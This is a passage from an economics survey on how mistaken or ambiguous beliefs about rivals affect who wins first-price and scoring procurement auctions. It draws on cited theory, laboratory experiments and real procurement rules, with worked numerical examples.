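More generally, the mistaken bidder beats any rival whose value is less than 4/3 of the mistaken bidder's value. The figures in the table are averages over all pairs of values.

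| | Neither mistaken | One mistaken | Both mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the lower value wins | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Winner's average value | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| Seller's average revenue | 0.333 | 0.396 | 0.444 |
| Average profit, mistaken bidder | – | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Average profit, correct bidder | 0.167 | 0.125 | – |

The bidder with the lower value wins one auction in eight, but the loss in value is less than 2%, because this happens only when the two values are fairly close. When the two bidding rules differ only slightly, doubling the gap between them roughly doubles the chance that the lower-value bidder wins and quadruples the value lost.

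The mistake hurts the correct bidder more than the mistaken one, because the mistaken bidder pays too much but also wins some auctions the rival would have won. A bidder with value 0.6 who bids b against a correct rival earns 0.18 − 2(b − 0.3)² on average, for bids up to 0.5. Bidding 0.35 instead of 0.30 costs only 0.005 on average, so the bidder has little reason to pay for better research.

Knowing each other's bidding rules would not restore the order in this example, because the bidders disagree about how likely different values are, and neither rule contains that information. A bidder with the correct prior who learns that the rival bids two thirds of their value still does best to bid half of their own. The mistaken bidder, told that the rival bids half their value, would still bid 0.40 with a value of 0.6.

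In a second-price auction, both bidders would bid their values and the higher value would win, whatever either believed about the distribution. A fixed ranking in a first-price auction doesn't guarantee this result when the bidders' beliefs differ, because Feffer's definition compares types under one prior at a time. In a coarse beliefs equilibrium, bidders can disagree about the distribution without harm only because each has learned enough to bid correctly.

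### Mistakes that do not change the bid

To choose a bid, a first-price bidder needs to know only the average of the rival values below their own. A wrong prior that gives the right average still leads to the right bid, as in the earlier example where 90% of rivals had values above 0.6.

*Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity* (Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren, 2007) reports an experiment that used two distributions with this property. Three quarters of values lie below 1/2 in the low-value distribution, compared with one quarter in the high-value distribution. In both, values are spread evenly within each half of the range.

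| Bidder's value | Risk-neutral bid, low-value distribution | Risk-neutral bid, high-value distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

A bidder who is wrong about which distribution applies bids wrongly only if their value is above 1/2. For example, a bidder with value 0.55 who thinks the high-value distribution applies beats a bidder with value 0.6 who thinks the low-value one does. But under either belief, bidders with values above 1/2 bid more than 0.25 and those with values below 1/2 bid at most 0.25, so this disagreement can change the winner only if both values are above 1/2.

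Aryal and Kim give a more general condition. Suppose bidders think the true distribution may be contaminated, with a 20% probability that the rival's value comes from some other distribution, which could be any distribution. A bidder who plans for the worst assumes that in those cases the rival has the highest possible value and wins. This multiplies the chance of winning by 0.8 at every bid below that rival's, so the bid that was best before is still best. The bid depends on f(v)/F(v), which stays the same when both f(v) and F(v) are multiplied by 0.8.

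In scoring auctions, a mistake in the prior is also harmless if it only moves probability between types that tie. Feffer points out that such a mistake leaves the distribution of scores, and therefore every bid, unchanged. Under the price-quality ratio with η = 2, for example, only the distribution of the product mf matters. If the ranking is not fixed, which types tie depends on the prior, so a seller cannot tell in advance which mistakes are harmless.

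### Bidders who allow for several priors

Bidders may be aware that they don't know the distribution of types. Economists call this ambiguity, and often assume that people dislike it. In the simplest model, a bidder has a set of possible priors and judges each bid by the prior that gives it the lowest expected utility. Lo (1998), in *Sealed bid auctions with uncertainty averse bidders*, derived the unique equilibrium of the first-price auction for such bidders.

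Suppose both bidders think that F(v) = vᵏ for some k between 1 and 2. The chance that the rival's value is below any given level is smallest when k = 2, so both bid two thirds of their value, as if they were sure that F(v) = v². Aryal and Kim show that bidders who share such a worst-case distribution follow a strictly increasing bid function, so the bidder with the higher value still wins. The bidders' sets of priors may differ, as long as the worst case is the same. Aryal and Kim justify the assumption of a shared worst case with timber auctions, where all bidders inspect the same tract of forest. If one bidder's set contained only the uniform distribution, they would bid as in the auction with one mistaken bidder, and the bidder with the lower value would sometimes win.

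*First-price Sealed-bid Auctions with Smoothly Ambiguity-Averse Bidders* (Ma and Riedel, 2026) replaces the single worst case with a more gradual aversion to ambiguity. As bidders become more averse, their bids rise toward those in the worst-case model. The bids always lie between those they would make under the least and most competitive priors. In the symmetric equilibrium, a higher value never leads to a lower bid.

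Ambiguity aversion may also explain why people in experiments tend to bid more than theory predicts for risk-neutral bidders. According to *Ambiguity Aversion in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Salo and Weber, 1995), it makes bidders underestimate their chances of winning. This doesn't change bids if bidders scale down every chance by the same factor, as in the contamination example. Bids rise if bidders scale down small chances by a larger factor than large ones. For example, a bidder who squares every probability treats a 60% chance as 36% and a 30% chance as 9%, so lowering a bid enough to halve the chance of winning seems to cut it to a quarter.

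### Planning for the worst with only an average

Gretschko and Mass study cautious bidders who know only the average value and the range of possible values. Each bidder forms a "mental model", made up of a belief about rivals for every possible value and a bidding strategy that is an equilibrium given those beliefs. Bidders choose the model in which their best bid earns the least. Gretschko and Mass show that the same model is worst for every bidder, and call it the worst-case equilibrium.

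In their example, there are two bidders, the possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the average is 0.5.

| Own value | Belief about the rival's value | Bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (33%) or 0.75 (67%) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 (50%) or 0.75 (50%) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 for certain | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 (18%), 0.25 (9%), 0.5 (27%) or 0.75 (45%) | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 (29%), 0.25 (10%), 0.5 (19%), 0.75 (17%) or 1 (25%) | 0.61 to 0.71 |

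A bidder with a value below the average can believe that nobody has a lower one. The bidder then expects no profit and bids their full value. A bidder with value 0.75 can't believe this, because the average would be too high. Under this bidder's worst belief, bidding low has no advantage, since bids of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 win 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11 of the time, given that ties go to the higher value, and all earn about 0.136. Bidders with values above the average randomise over a range, because a rival with the same value could narrowly outbid any predictable bid.

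The bidders in the table all hold different beliefs, yet the higher value always wins, so disagreement about the distribution doesn't always change the ranking. Here each belief depends only on the bidder's own value, and each range of bids starts where the one below it ends. Gretschko and Mass note that other mental models have equilibria in which a lower value can win.

The ranking can fail when only one bidder plans for the worst. That bidder never loses to a rival with a lower value, because the rival never bids above the top of the range shown for its value, whatever its mental model. But the worst-case bidder may beat a rival with a higher value. Suppose a rival with value 1 believes that half the population has value 0 and half has value 1, which also averages 0.5. This rival expects to win half the time with a bid near 0, so it never bids above 0.5. A worst-case bidder with value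 0.5 bids 0.5 and almost always wins, though at no profit.

An obvious objection, as in that last case, is that bidders with below-average values go to the trouble of bidding for no gain. In an earlier draft, *Worst-Case Subjective-Belief Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, Gretschko and Mass concede that it seems counterintuitive for bidders to coordinate on the equilibrium that pays them least. They argue that it protects a bidder against being wrong about how rivals are bidding. Bidders pay heavily for this protection, and the seller's revenue is higher than in a second-price auction for any true distribution with the given average.

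### Learning the wrong lesson from past auctions

Bidders can misread past auctions when they use them to correct a wrong prior. *Auction design with data-driven misspecifications* (Jehiel and Mierendorff, 2024) considers a mix of experienced bidders, who bid optimally, and novices, who rely on records of past bids and of what the object later turned out to be worth to each bidder. The records don't show what past bidders knew when they bid.

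In the simplest case, there are two bidders, and the object turns out to be worth either 1 or 0 to each. A bidder's private signal is the probability that the object will be worth 1 to them, so a bidder with a signal of 0.7 has an expected value of 0.7. The signals are correlated, perhaps because both reflect how difficult a project is, but a bidder who knows their own signal would learn nothing more about their own value from the rival's.

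In the records, rivals bid more in auctions where the object turned out to be valuable. A novice concludes that a high rival bid is good news about their own value, without realising that their signal already contains this information. They count it twice, so they bid too much when their signal is good and too little when it is bad.

The mistake distorts bids even in the second-price auction, where an experienced bidder bids their expected value. Suppose signals are uniform on [0, 1], and both bidders receive the same signal half the time and independent signals otherwise. If novices are rare, Jehiel and Mierendorff's formula gives a bid of 0.82 for a novice with a signal of 0.7 and 0.76 for one with a signal of 0.65. The novice with the 0.65 signal therefore beats an experienced bidder whose expected value is 0.75. Prior-free bids do not prevent this, because the novice misjudges how the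 rival's bid relates to the novice's own value.

In this symmetric case with two possible final values, the ranking is unchanged if the signals are independent, if everyone is experienced, or if everyone is a novice, since novices all distort their bids in the same way. With correlated signals and a mix of bidders, both the second-price auction and the symmetric equilibrium of the first-price auction sometimes give the object to the wrong bidder. The second-price auction can be the less efficient of the two. In one numerical example, Jehiel and Mierendorff add a small share of novices to an experienced population and find that efficiency falls about two and a half times as fast in the second-price auction as in the first-price auction.

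Their main theorem covers a broad class of auctions in which a higher bid gives a better chance of winning. If the object has at least three possible values, then for almost all distributions of signals, no smooth auction in this class is efficient when some bidders are novices and others are experienced.

The proof starts with the experienced bidders. One may be certain that the object is worth 0.5, while another thinks it equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Both have the same expected value, so they must bid the same in an efficient auction. But because signals are correlated, they generally have different beliefs about the rival. If the winner's own bid affected the price, these beliefs would affect how far below their expected value each of them bid. The auction must therefore be equivalent to a second-price auction, where novices don't bid their expected values.

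This result depends on novices misreading correlated signals in one particular way, and the inefficiency would disappear if signals were precise enough to reveal what the object will be worth. It therefore does not show that mistaken bidders make every auction inefficient.

### Bidding without a prior

In *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kasberger and Schlag (2022) drop the assumptions of a prior and of equilibrium. They surveyed academics and consultants who work on auctions and received 27 replies. Most respondents said that working out rivals' values, beliefs and bids was a serious or substantial problem, and only one suggested estimating equilibrium behaviour to find a bid.

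Kasberger and Schlag consider a bidder who rules out what seems impossible, then chooses the bid with the smallest worst-case shortfall. The shortfall is the difference between what the bid earns and what the best bid would have earned had the bidder known the distribution of rivals' bids.

Suppose a bidder with value v rules out nothing. If every rival bids 0, a bid of b wins but pays b more than necessary. If the highest rival bid is just above b, the bidder misses a profit of almost v − b. These two losses are equal when b = v/2, which minimises the larger of them. If the bidder is confident that the highest rival bid will be at least L, the same reasoning gives

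b = (v + L)/2.

With L = 0, this happens to be the equilibrium bid for two bidders with uniform values. But the rule does not depend on the number of rivals. Against four rivals with uniform values, the equilibrium bid would be 80% of the bidder's value.

Another of their rules accounts for the number of rivals. The bidder assumes that each rival has a 15% chance of bidding independently and at random between L and v, and might otherwise bid anything above L. With L = 0, the bidder bids about 52% of their value against one rival and 68% against four.

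If all bidders use the same rule with the same L, the bidder with the higher value wins. But L is a personal judgement, so bidders can disagree about it. A bidder with value 0.6 and L = 0.2 bids 0.40 and beats a bidder with value 0.7 and L = 0, who bids 0.35. These are the same bids as when one bidder had the wrong prior, so a rule that needs no prior can lead to the same reversal.

Kasberger and Schlag tested their rules on data from a laboratory experiment and American timber auctions. The table shows the average shortfall as a percentage of the bidder's maximum possible payoff.

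| | Laboratory, known distribution | Laboratory, unknown distribution | Timber auctions, loggers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual bids | 13.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Equilibrium bids | 4.2 | – | 1.2 |
| (v + L)/2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Rule with 15% random bids | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The actual bidders did worse on average than either rule. In the laboratory they typically bid too much, and in the timber auctions they bid too little, perhaps because they underestimated the competition. The timber figures rest on values that Kasberger and Schlag estimated from similar auctions with open, rising bids. These results measure how well a single bidder would have done against the bids that others actually made, not who would have won if everyone had switched to the new rules.

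### What people do when the distribution is unknown

The laboratory data come from *Asymmetric Auction Experiments With(out) Commonly Known Beliefs* (Güth and Ivanova-Stenzel, 2002), which found that withholding the distribution of values did not change behaviour much and might even make it look more rational. This fits the smaller shortfall in the table, although Kasberger and Schlag used only the first round of bidding, with 70 bids in each version. Because each auction matched a weak bidder with a strong one, whose values came from a higher range, the equilibrium ranking isn't fixed even if everyone knows the distributions.

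Chen and colleagues gave both bidders the same distribution in their experiment with the low-value and high-value distributions. They ran 20 sessions with 160 participants, using first-price and second-price auctions with known and unknown distributions. In the first-price auctions, participants bid less when the distribution was unknown. The worst-case models predict the opposite, since a bidder who fears strong rivals should bid more. Chen and colleagues say the result is consistent with participants liking ambiguity, which in their model means giving more weight to the favourable possibility that rivals have low values.

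In that model, the higher value still wins if all bidders have the same attitude to ambiguity, whether they all like it or all dislike it. But a drop in the average bid doesn't show that everyone reacted alike. If optimists and pessimists bid against each other, a pessimist with value 0.55 could outbid an optimist with value 0.6, as can also happen when two bidders assume different distributions.

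## How well does the theory fit real procurement?

Feffer's results concern first-score auctions, the standard format in public procurement. Sano and Tsuruoka (2025), in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, know of no public buyer that uses the second-score format, where the ranking of sellers never depends on the prior. In practice, then, the ranking depends on the buyer's scoring rule and on how closely real sellers and evaluators resemble those in the model.

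### The rules in use

Many American state transport departments divide price by quality, including those of Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Michigan, North Carolina and South Dakota, according to Hanazono and colleagues. Australia's health department has a similar rule, and Japan awards most of its public contracts to the firm with the lowest price per unit of quality.

Weighted sums are more common in Europe. *Bidding on price and quality* (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023) reports that 57% of public contracts above €150,000 in 2021 went to the best combination of price and quality rather than the lowest price. Buyers usually add weighted points for price and quality. If the price points fall in a straight line as the price rises, the rule is quasilinear and passes Feffer's test. Another common formula compares each price with the lowest one submitted, so a firm's score depends on its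 rivals' bids and Feffer's test doesn't apply.

Chilean hospitals buy medicines on a public platform that gives them a template to adjust. Feffer and Tokarski, citing Allende and colleagues (2024), report that each hospital sets its own weights on price, delivery terms and other features. A supplier may therefore bid in hundreds of auctions with slightly different rules.

### Japan's base points

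*Structural Estimation of the Scoring Auction Model* (Nakabayashi and Hirose, 2016) describes how Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation buys civil engineering work. A firm that proposes no improvements gets 100 quality points. It can earn more, for instance five points for each decibel of noise reduction, up to a project-specific cap of between 150 and 200. The ministry divides each firm's total points by its price, and the firm with the highest result wins.

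If the cost of improving on the basic version has the form Feffer assumes, adding a constant to quality, such as the 100 base points, makes a ratio rule fail his test. The cap can also change the ranking.

Nakabayashi and Hirose use a different cost function, but the ranking isn't fixed under that one either. In its quadratic form, a firm that offers Q points has a cost of

(Q − a)² + θ,

where a is the number of points it can offer at no extra cost, and both a and θ are private. If the firm receives s per point, its best offer is a + s/2 points, and its profit is

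s²/4 + a·s − θ.

Two firms tie under every prior only if one's profit is a constant multiple of the other's at every s. Here the term s²/4 is the same for all firms, so the multiple would have to be 1, and only identical firms can tie under every prior.

The effect may be tiny, though. Suppose points are measured in hundreds and prices as a share of the ministry's own cost estimate. One firm can offer 130 points at no extra cost and has θ = 0.791, while another can offer 100 and has θ = 0.626. Both break even at about 0.55 per hundred points. Even if competition were weak enough for them to bid around 0.65, the prior could change the winner only if the second firm's θ fell within a range less than 0.1% wide. The firms are invented, but as in the earlier quality discount example, failing the test makes little practical difference.

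The cost function itself is hard to check. Nakabayashi and Hirose point out that a bid of price and quality contains just enough information to recover two private cost parameters, so none is left to test whether the cost function has the right form. They try exponents of 2, 3 and 4. Since Feffer's test depends on that form, a buyer with thousands of past bids may still not know whether its rule passes.

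A buyer could avoid the question by setting a quality standard and letting firms compete on price alone. Each firm's type then reduces to a single cost, so the prior does not change the ranking. Nakabayashi and Hirose simulate this for the ministry, whose utility they measure as quality points per unit of price. With quadratic costs and a standard of 160 points, utility falls by just under 1%; with a standard of 130, it falls by more than 7%. The comparison leaves out what the ministry would save by not evaluating proposals.

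### Learning from past bids

The main objection to Feffer's approach is that a firm doesn't need to know the distribution of its rivals' types if it can see how they bid. In a first-score auction, a seller's best score depends on its own costs and the distribution of rival scores. In the earlier example, Seller A's discounted price of 2.053 came directly from such a distribution, even though the ranking under that rule isn't fixed.

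Economists already use this logic to estimate costs. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed how to recover bidders' private values in first-price auctions from the bids alone, and Nakabayashi and Hirose extend the method to scoring auctions. Suppose n firms bid under a ratio rule, and write G and g for the distribution function and density of each firm's price per unit of quality. A firm that bids price p and quality q, and so a ratio of s = p/q, must have a cost of

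p − q · (1 − G(s)) / ((n − 1) · g(s)).

*Nonparametric identification and estimation of score auctions in multi-attribute procurement* does the same for pseudotypes under quasilinear rules. These methods assume that firms bid optimally. A firm choosing its own bid has an easier task, because it already knows its costs and has to estimate only G.

Some firms have plenty of data for estimating the distribution of scores, despite Feffer's argument that large contracts come up too rarely for bidders to learn from experience. The Japanese sample contains 5,142 scoring auctions between January 2010 and August 2014, or about 90 a month, with around ten bidders in each and an average winning price of about 423 million yen. A firm that bids regularly in this market could estimate the distribution quite well, so the number of moments it would need in theory hardly matters.

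Past scores, however, are a reliable guide only if rivals keep bidding in the same way. One reason they might not, according to Feffer, is that the number of bidders varies. He suggests that this generally makes old data hard to interpret, because the ranking of types can change with the number of bidders, but that equilibrium invariance may let a firm interpret the data anyway.

The difficulty arises even in an ordinary first-price auction. Suppose a bidder has watched many auctions between two bidders with uniform values, where bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The bidder now has a value of 0.8 and faces four rivals. If they bid as in the past, 0.50 would always win. But with five bidders, the rivals bid 80% of their values instead of 50%. A bid of 0.50 then wins only 15% of the time and earns 0.046 on average, compared with 0.066 for the equilibrium bid of 0.64. To find that bid,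 the bidder has to infer values from the old bids, here by doubling each bid, and then solve for the equilibrium with five bidders.

A fixed ranking makes the same correction easier in a scoring auction, because a single number κ describes each firm's competitive strength and the firm's score reveals it. Under Feffer's price-quality ratio with η = 2, for example,

κ = s²/4 − (s/2) · (1 − G(s)) / ((n − 1) · g(s)).

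A firm can apply this formula to auctions of any size, pool the results, and find its next bid by averaging over the κ of the strongest rival. It needs only records of scores, not the combinations of costs that produced them.

Without a fixed ranking, a score doesn't identify a firm's competitive strength in this way. But if the buyer also publishes prices and qualities, a rival can still recover both cost parameters, as Nakabayashi and Hirose do with a rule and cost function that lack a fixed ranking. The rival can then work out the equilibrium for the new number of bidders, but must solve the fixed-point problem that Feffer thinks firms may find too hard. So his answer shows that a fixed ranking makes old data easier to use, but not that firms need one to learn. It also doesn't help when costs change, since even a firm that knows the ranking then needs new averages.

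Collusion is another reason to be careful with old bids. If a cartel chose the winners, past scores reflect its agreement, and the formulas above would give the wrong costs. Feffer's model doesn't cover this case because its sellers bid once and independently. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, note that buyers who suspect collusion often lack the formal evidence for legal action, and suggest designing auctions that make collusion harder.

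### Experiments on scoring auctions

Camboni and colleagues tested whether bidding on two dimensions is too complicated for people to do well. Pairs of students at Bocconi University in Milan acted as sellers for 15 rounds, with 72 students in each of five versions of the auction. In the main version, each seller chose a price p and a quality q, and the highest value of 50 + 2q − p won. Providing quality q cost the seller q²/(4θ), where θ was a whole number from 1 to 10. Only the seller knew their own θ, but everyone knew that each value was equally likely.

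Half of the seller's problem, choosing quality, required no beliefs about the rival. At quality q, an extra unit adds 2 to the score and costs q/(2θ), so the best quality is 4θ whatever the rival does. For example, a seller with θ = 5 should offer a quality of 20.

In two other versions, sellers bid on both price and quality but could choose from only two prices or two qualities. In the remaining two, they competed only on price, with quality fixed at 16, or only on quality, with price fixed at 32. In theory, the full scoring auction is best for the buyer, the quality-only auction ranks fourth, and the price-only auction ranks last. The seller with the higher θ should always win in all five.

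| Version | Buyer's share of potential surplus | Total surplus achieved | Surplus lost because the higher-cost seller won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 66.5% | 83.4% | 1.6% |
| Price and quality | 62.5% | 82.3% | 6.3% |
| Two prices, any quality | 62.0% | 80.5% | 7.1% |
| Any price, two qualities | 59.7% | 80.1% | 5.7% |

In Camboni and colleagues' experiment with students, the price-only auction did worst overall, as predicted, losing 5.4% of the surplus because contracts went to the wrong bidders. Unexpectedly, the quality-only auction did at least as well as the full scoring auction. Students made larger errors when they had to choose two numbers, and offered worse scores than predicted. The researchers found a similar amount of unexplained variation in the completion times that firms offered for Californian highway contracts, which suggests that professional bidders may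 also find scoring auctions complicated.

A quality-only auction also keeps its ranking fixed under Feffer's cost function, even when both m and f are private. If the price is P, a winner that provides effort e earns P − f − m·e, which equals m·[(P − f)/m − e]. Multiplying by m doesn't change which bid is best for a seller, so the seller with the highest (P − f)/m wins under every prior. EU law allows this kind of competition, and Camboni and colleagues know of a few Italian examples in care services.

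The other experiment, *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement* (Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, 2018), varied the weight on price. Ninety students at Luiss University in Rome bid in groups of five for 11 rounds, without learning any results until the end. The experiment assigned each student a different quality level between 0 and 1 in every round, and the students bid only a discount on a maximum price of 1. A student with quality q had a cost of 1/4 + 3q²/4. The discount counted for either one third or two thirds of the score, and quality for the rest.

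| Winner's rank by break-even score | Discount counts for 1/3 | Discount counts for 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 94.95% | 43.43% |
| Second | 5.05% | 42.42% |
| Third | 0% | 11.11% |
| Fourth | 0% | 3.03% |

The difference matters less than it appears to, because the second rule makes the leading firms nearly equal. When the discount counts for two thirds, firms with qualities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 have the best break-even scores, at 0.555, 0.553 and 0.547. A small bidding error is enough to change the winner, but the buyer then loses very little. The gaps are much larger when the discount counts for one third, where the best firms have qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 and scores of 0.667, 0.648 and 0.623. Albano and colleagues find that bids were further from equilibrium under this one-third rule, even though the best firm nearly always won. Large bidding errors can therefore leave the order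 of the firms unchanged if the firms are far enough apart.

Neither experiment compares a fixed ranking with a changing one. Each seller had one private number, the predicted order stayed the same within every version, and neither experiment varied the prior. Albano and colleagues did change which firm was strongest, but they did so by changing the rule. The earlier experiments that Camboni and colleagues review mostly compared scoring auctions with price-only auctions, or varied how much sellers knew about the scoring rule.

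A direct test would give sellers two private cost parameters and check whether the same two sellers swap ranks when the prior changes. This would be difficult because the predicted reversals can be so small that ordinary bidding errors would hide them. An easier experiment would test the claim about information by telling some bidders only the two averages they need and showing others the whole distribution. Feffer's theory predicts that both groups could bid equally well when the ranking is fixed.

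### When evaluators disagree

In Feffer's model, sellers can calculate their own scores before they bid, but real sellers often can't because people judge the quality of their proposals. Sano and Tsuruoka cite a study by Takahashi (2018) of road and building contracts in Florida, where disagreement between reviewers about the same proposal accounted for about half of the variation in quality scores.

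One paper adds a random error to each seller's quality score under a quasilinear rule. The errors don't change which quality is best to offer. Sellers still bid truthfully in a second-score auction, but in a first-score auction the errors weaken competition and even the weakest seller shades its bid. A later version of the paper, Sano and Tsuruoka (2026), reaches the same conclusions.

With errors like these, the stronger seller doesn't always win, so the most a fixed ranking can determine is who is more likely to. A simple case shows how this works. Write scores as price minus quality, so that the lowest wins, and let k be a seller's net cost. Suppose a seller with score s beats a rival with score s′ with probability

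1/2 + (s′ − s)/(2a),

where a is the lead that makes winning certain. If the rival's score averages s̄, the seller maximises (s − k)(a + s̄ − s), which gives s = (a + s̄ + k)/2. Averaging this over all types gives s̄ = a + k̄, where k̄ is the average net cost, so the equilibrium score is

s = a + (k + k̄)/2.

The formula holds if sellers' net costs differ by at most 2a. Suppose a = 0.2 and k̄ = 0.80. A seller with a net cost of 0.75 bids 0.975, one with a net cost of 0.83 bids 1.015, and the first wins 60% of the time. In a second-score auction both would bid their net costs, so the gap between their bids would be 0.08 instead of 0.04, and the stronger seller would win 70% of the time. Sano and Tsuruoka also find that first-score bids lie closer together than second-score bids, which gives luck a larger role.

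In this case, noise reduces the number of moments sellers need to know from two to one. Changing the prior moves both bids by the same amount, so even the 60% chance stays fixed. With smaller errors, the gap between the bids generally depends on the prior, but the seller with the lower net cost still never bids the worse score.

This argument relies on a quasilinear rule, but Florida divides price by quality. Takahashi's simulations for Florida's rule suggest that greater disagreement between reviewers raises the average price and quality that sellers offer. When noise also changes the choice of quality, comparing net costs is no longer enough to determine which seller bids better.

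### Price points that depend on the lowest bid

Feffer and Tokarski ask when a supplier who understands one auction can apply the same reasoning to another with different weights. They call two auctions strategically analogous if relabelling each seller's bids and types turns one into the other. In their procurement model, each seller has a fixed, publicly known quality score qᵢ, perhaps for past performance, and bids only a price bᵢ. The buyer gives price a weight of λ. Under a linear rule, the total score is

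−λ·bᵢ + (1 − λ)·qᵢ,

and under a relative rule it is

λ·(lowest price)/bᵢ + (1 − λ)·qᵢ.

Changing λ preserves the strategic problem under the linear rule. For example, lowering λ from 1/2 to 1/3 doubles the value of a quality point from 1 to 2 units of money. This gives a seller with quality 0.3 and cost 1 an effective advantage of 0.3. The seller can work out what it would have bid in the old auction with a cost of 0.7, then add 0.3. If every seller makes the corresponding adjustment, the winner and all profits are the same as in the old auction with the adjusted costs. Sellers must also adjust their prior in the same way, since each now bids as a different type would have.

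The relative rule doesn't allow this, because changing λ can determine whether a seller can win at all. Suppose one seller has quality 0.9 and another 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the weaker seller scores at most 0.6 (0.4 for quality and 0.2 for price), while the stronger gets 0.72 from quality alone, so the weaker seller loses at any price. With λ = 0.6, the weaker seller wins if its rival's price is more than about 36% higher than its own. No relabelling can turn an auction that a seller always loses into one it can sometimes win. Feffer and Tokarski prove that the relative rule fails in this way unless all quality scores are equal. With a linear rule, a platform like Chile's could let hospitals adjust the price weight without forcing suppliers to learn a new game each time.

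Strategic analogy compares different rules, while equilibrium invariance compares different priors under one rule. Under the relative formula, a losing bid can also change who wins. Let λ = 0.4, and suppose one seller offers quality 0.5 at a price of 1 and another offers quality 0.65 at 1.3. The first wins by 0.700 to 0.698. If a third seller offers quality 0.1 at a price of 0.8, it scores only 0.46, but it lowers the points the other two sellers get for price. The second seller then beats the first by 0.636 to 0.620.

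Under Feffer's scoring rules, a third bid can't reverse the order of two sealed bids in this way. Nakabayashi and Hirose cite an estimate by Albano, Dini and Zampino (2009) that rules that make one firm's score depend on other firms' bids cost the buyer about 11%.
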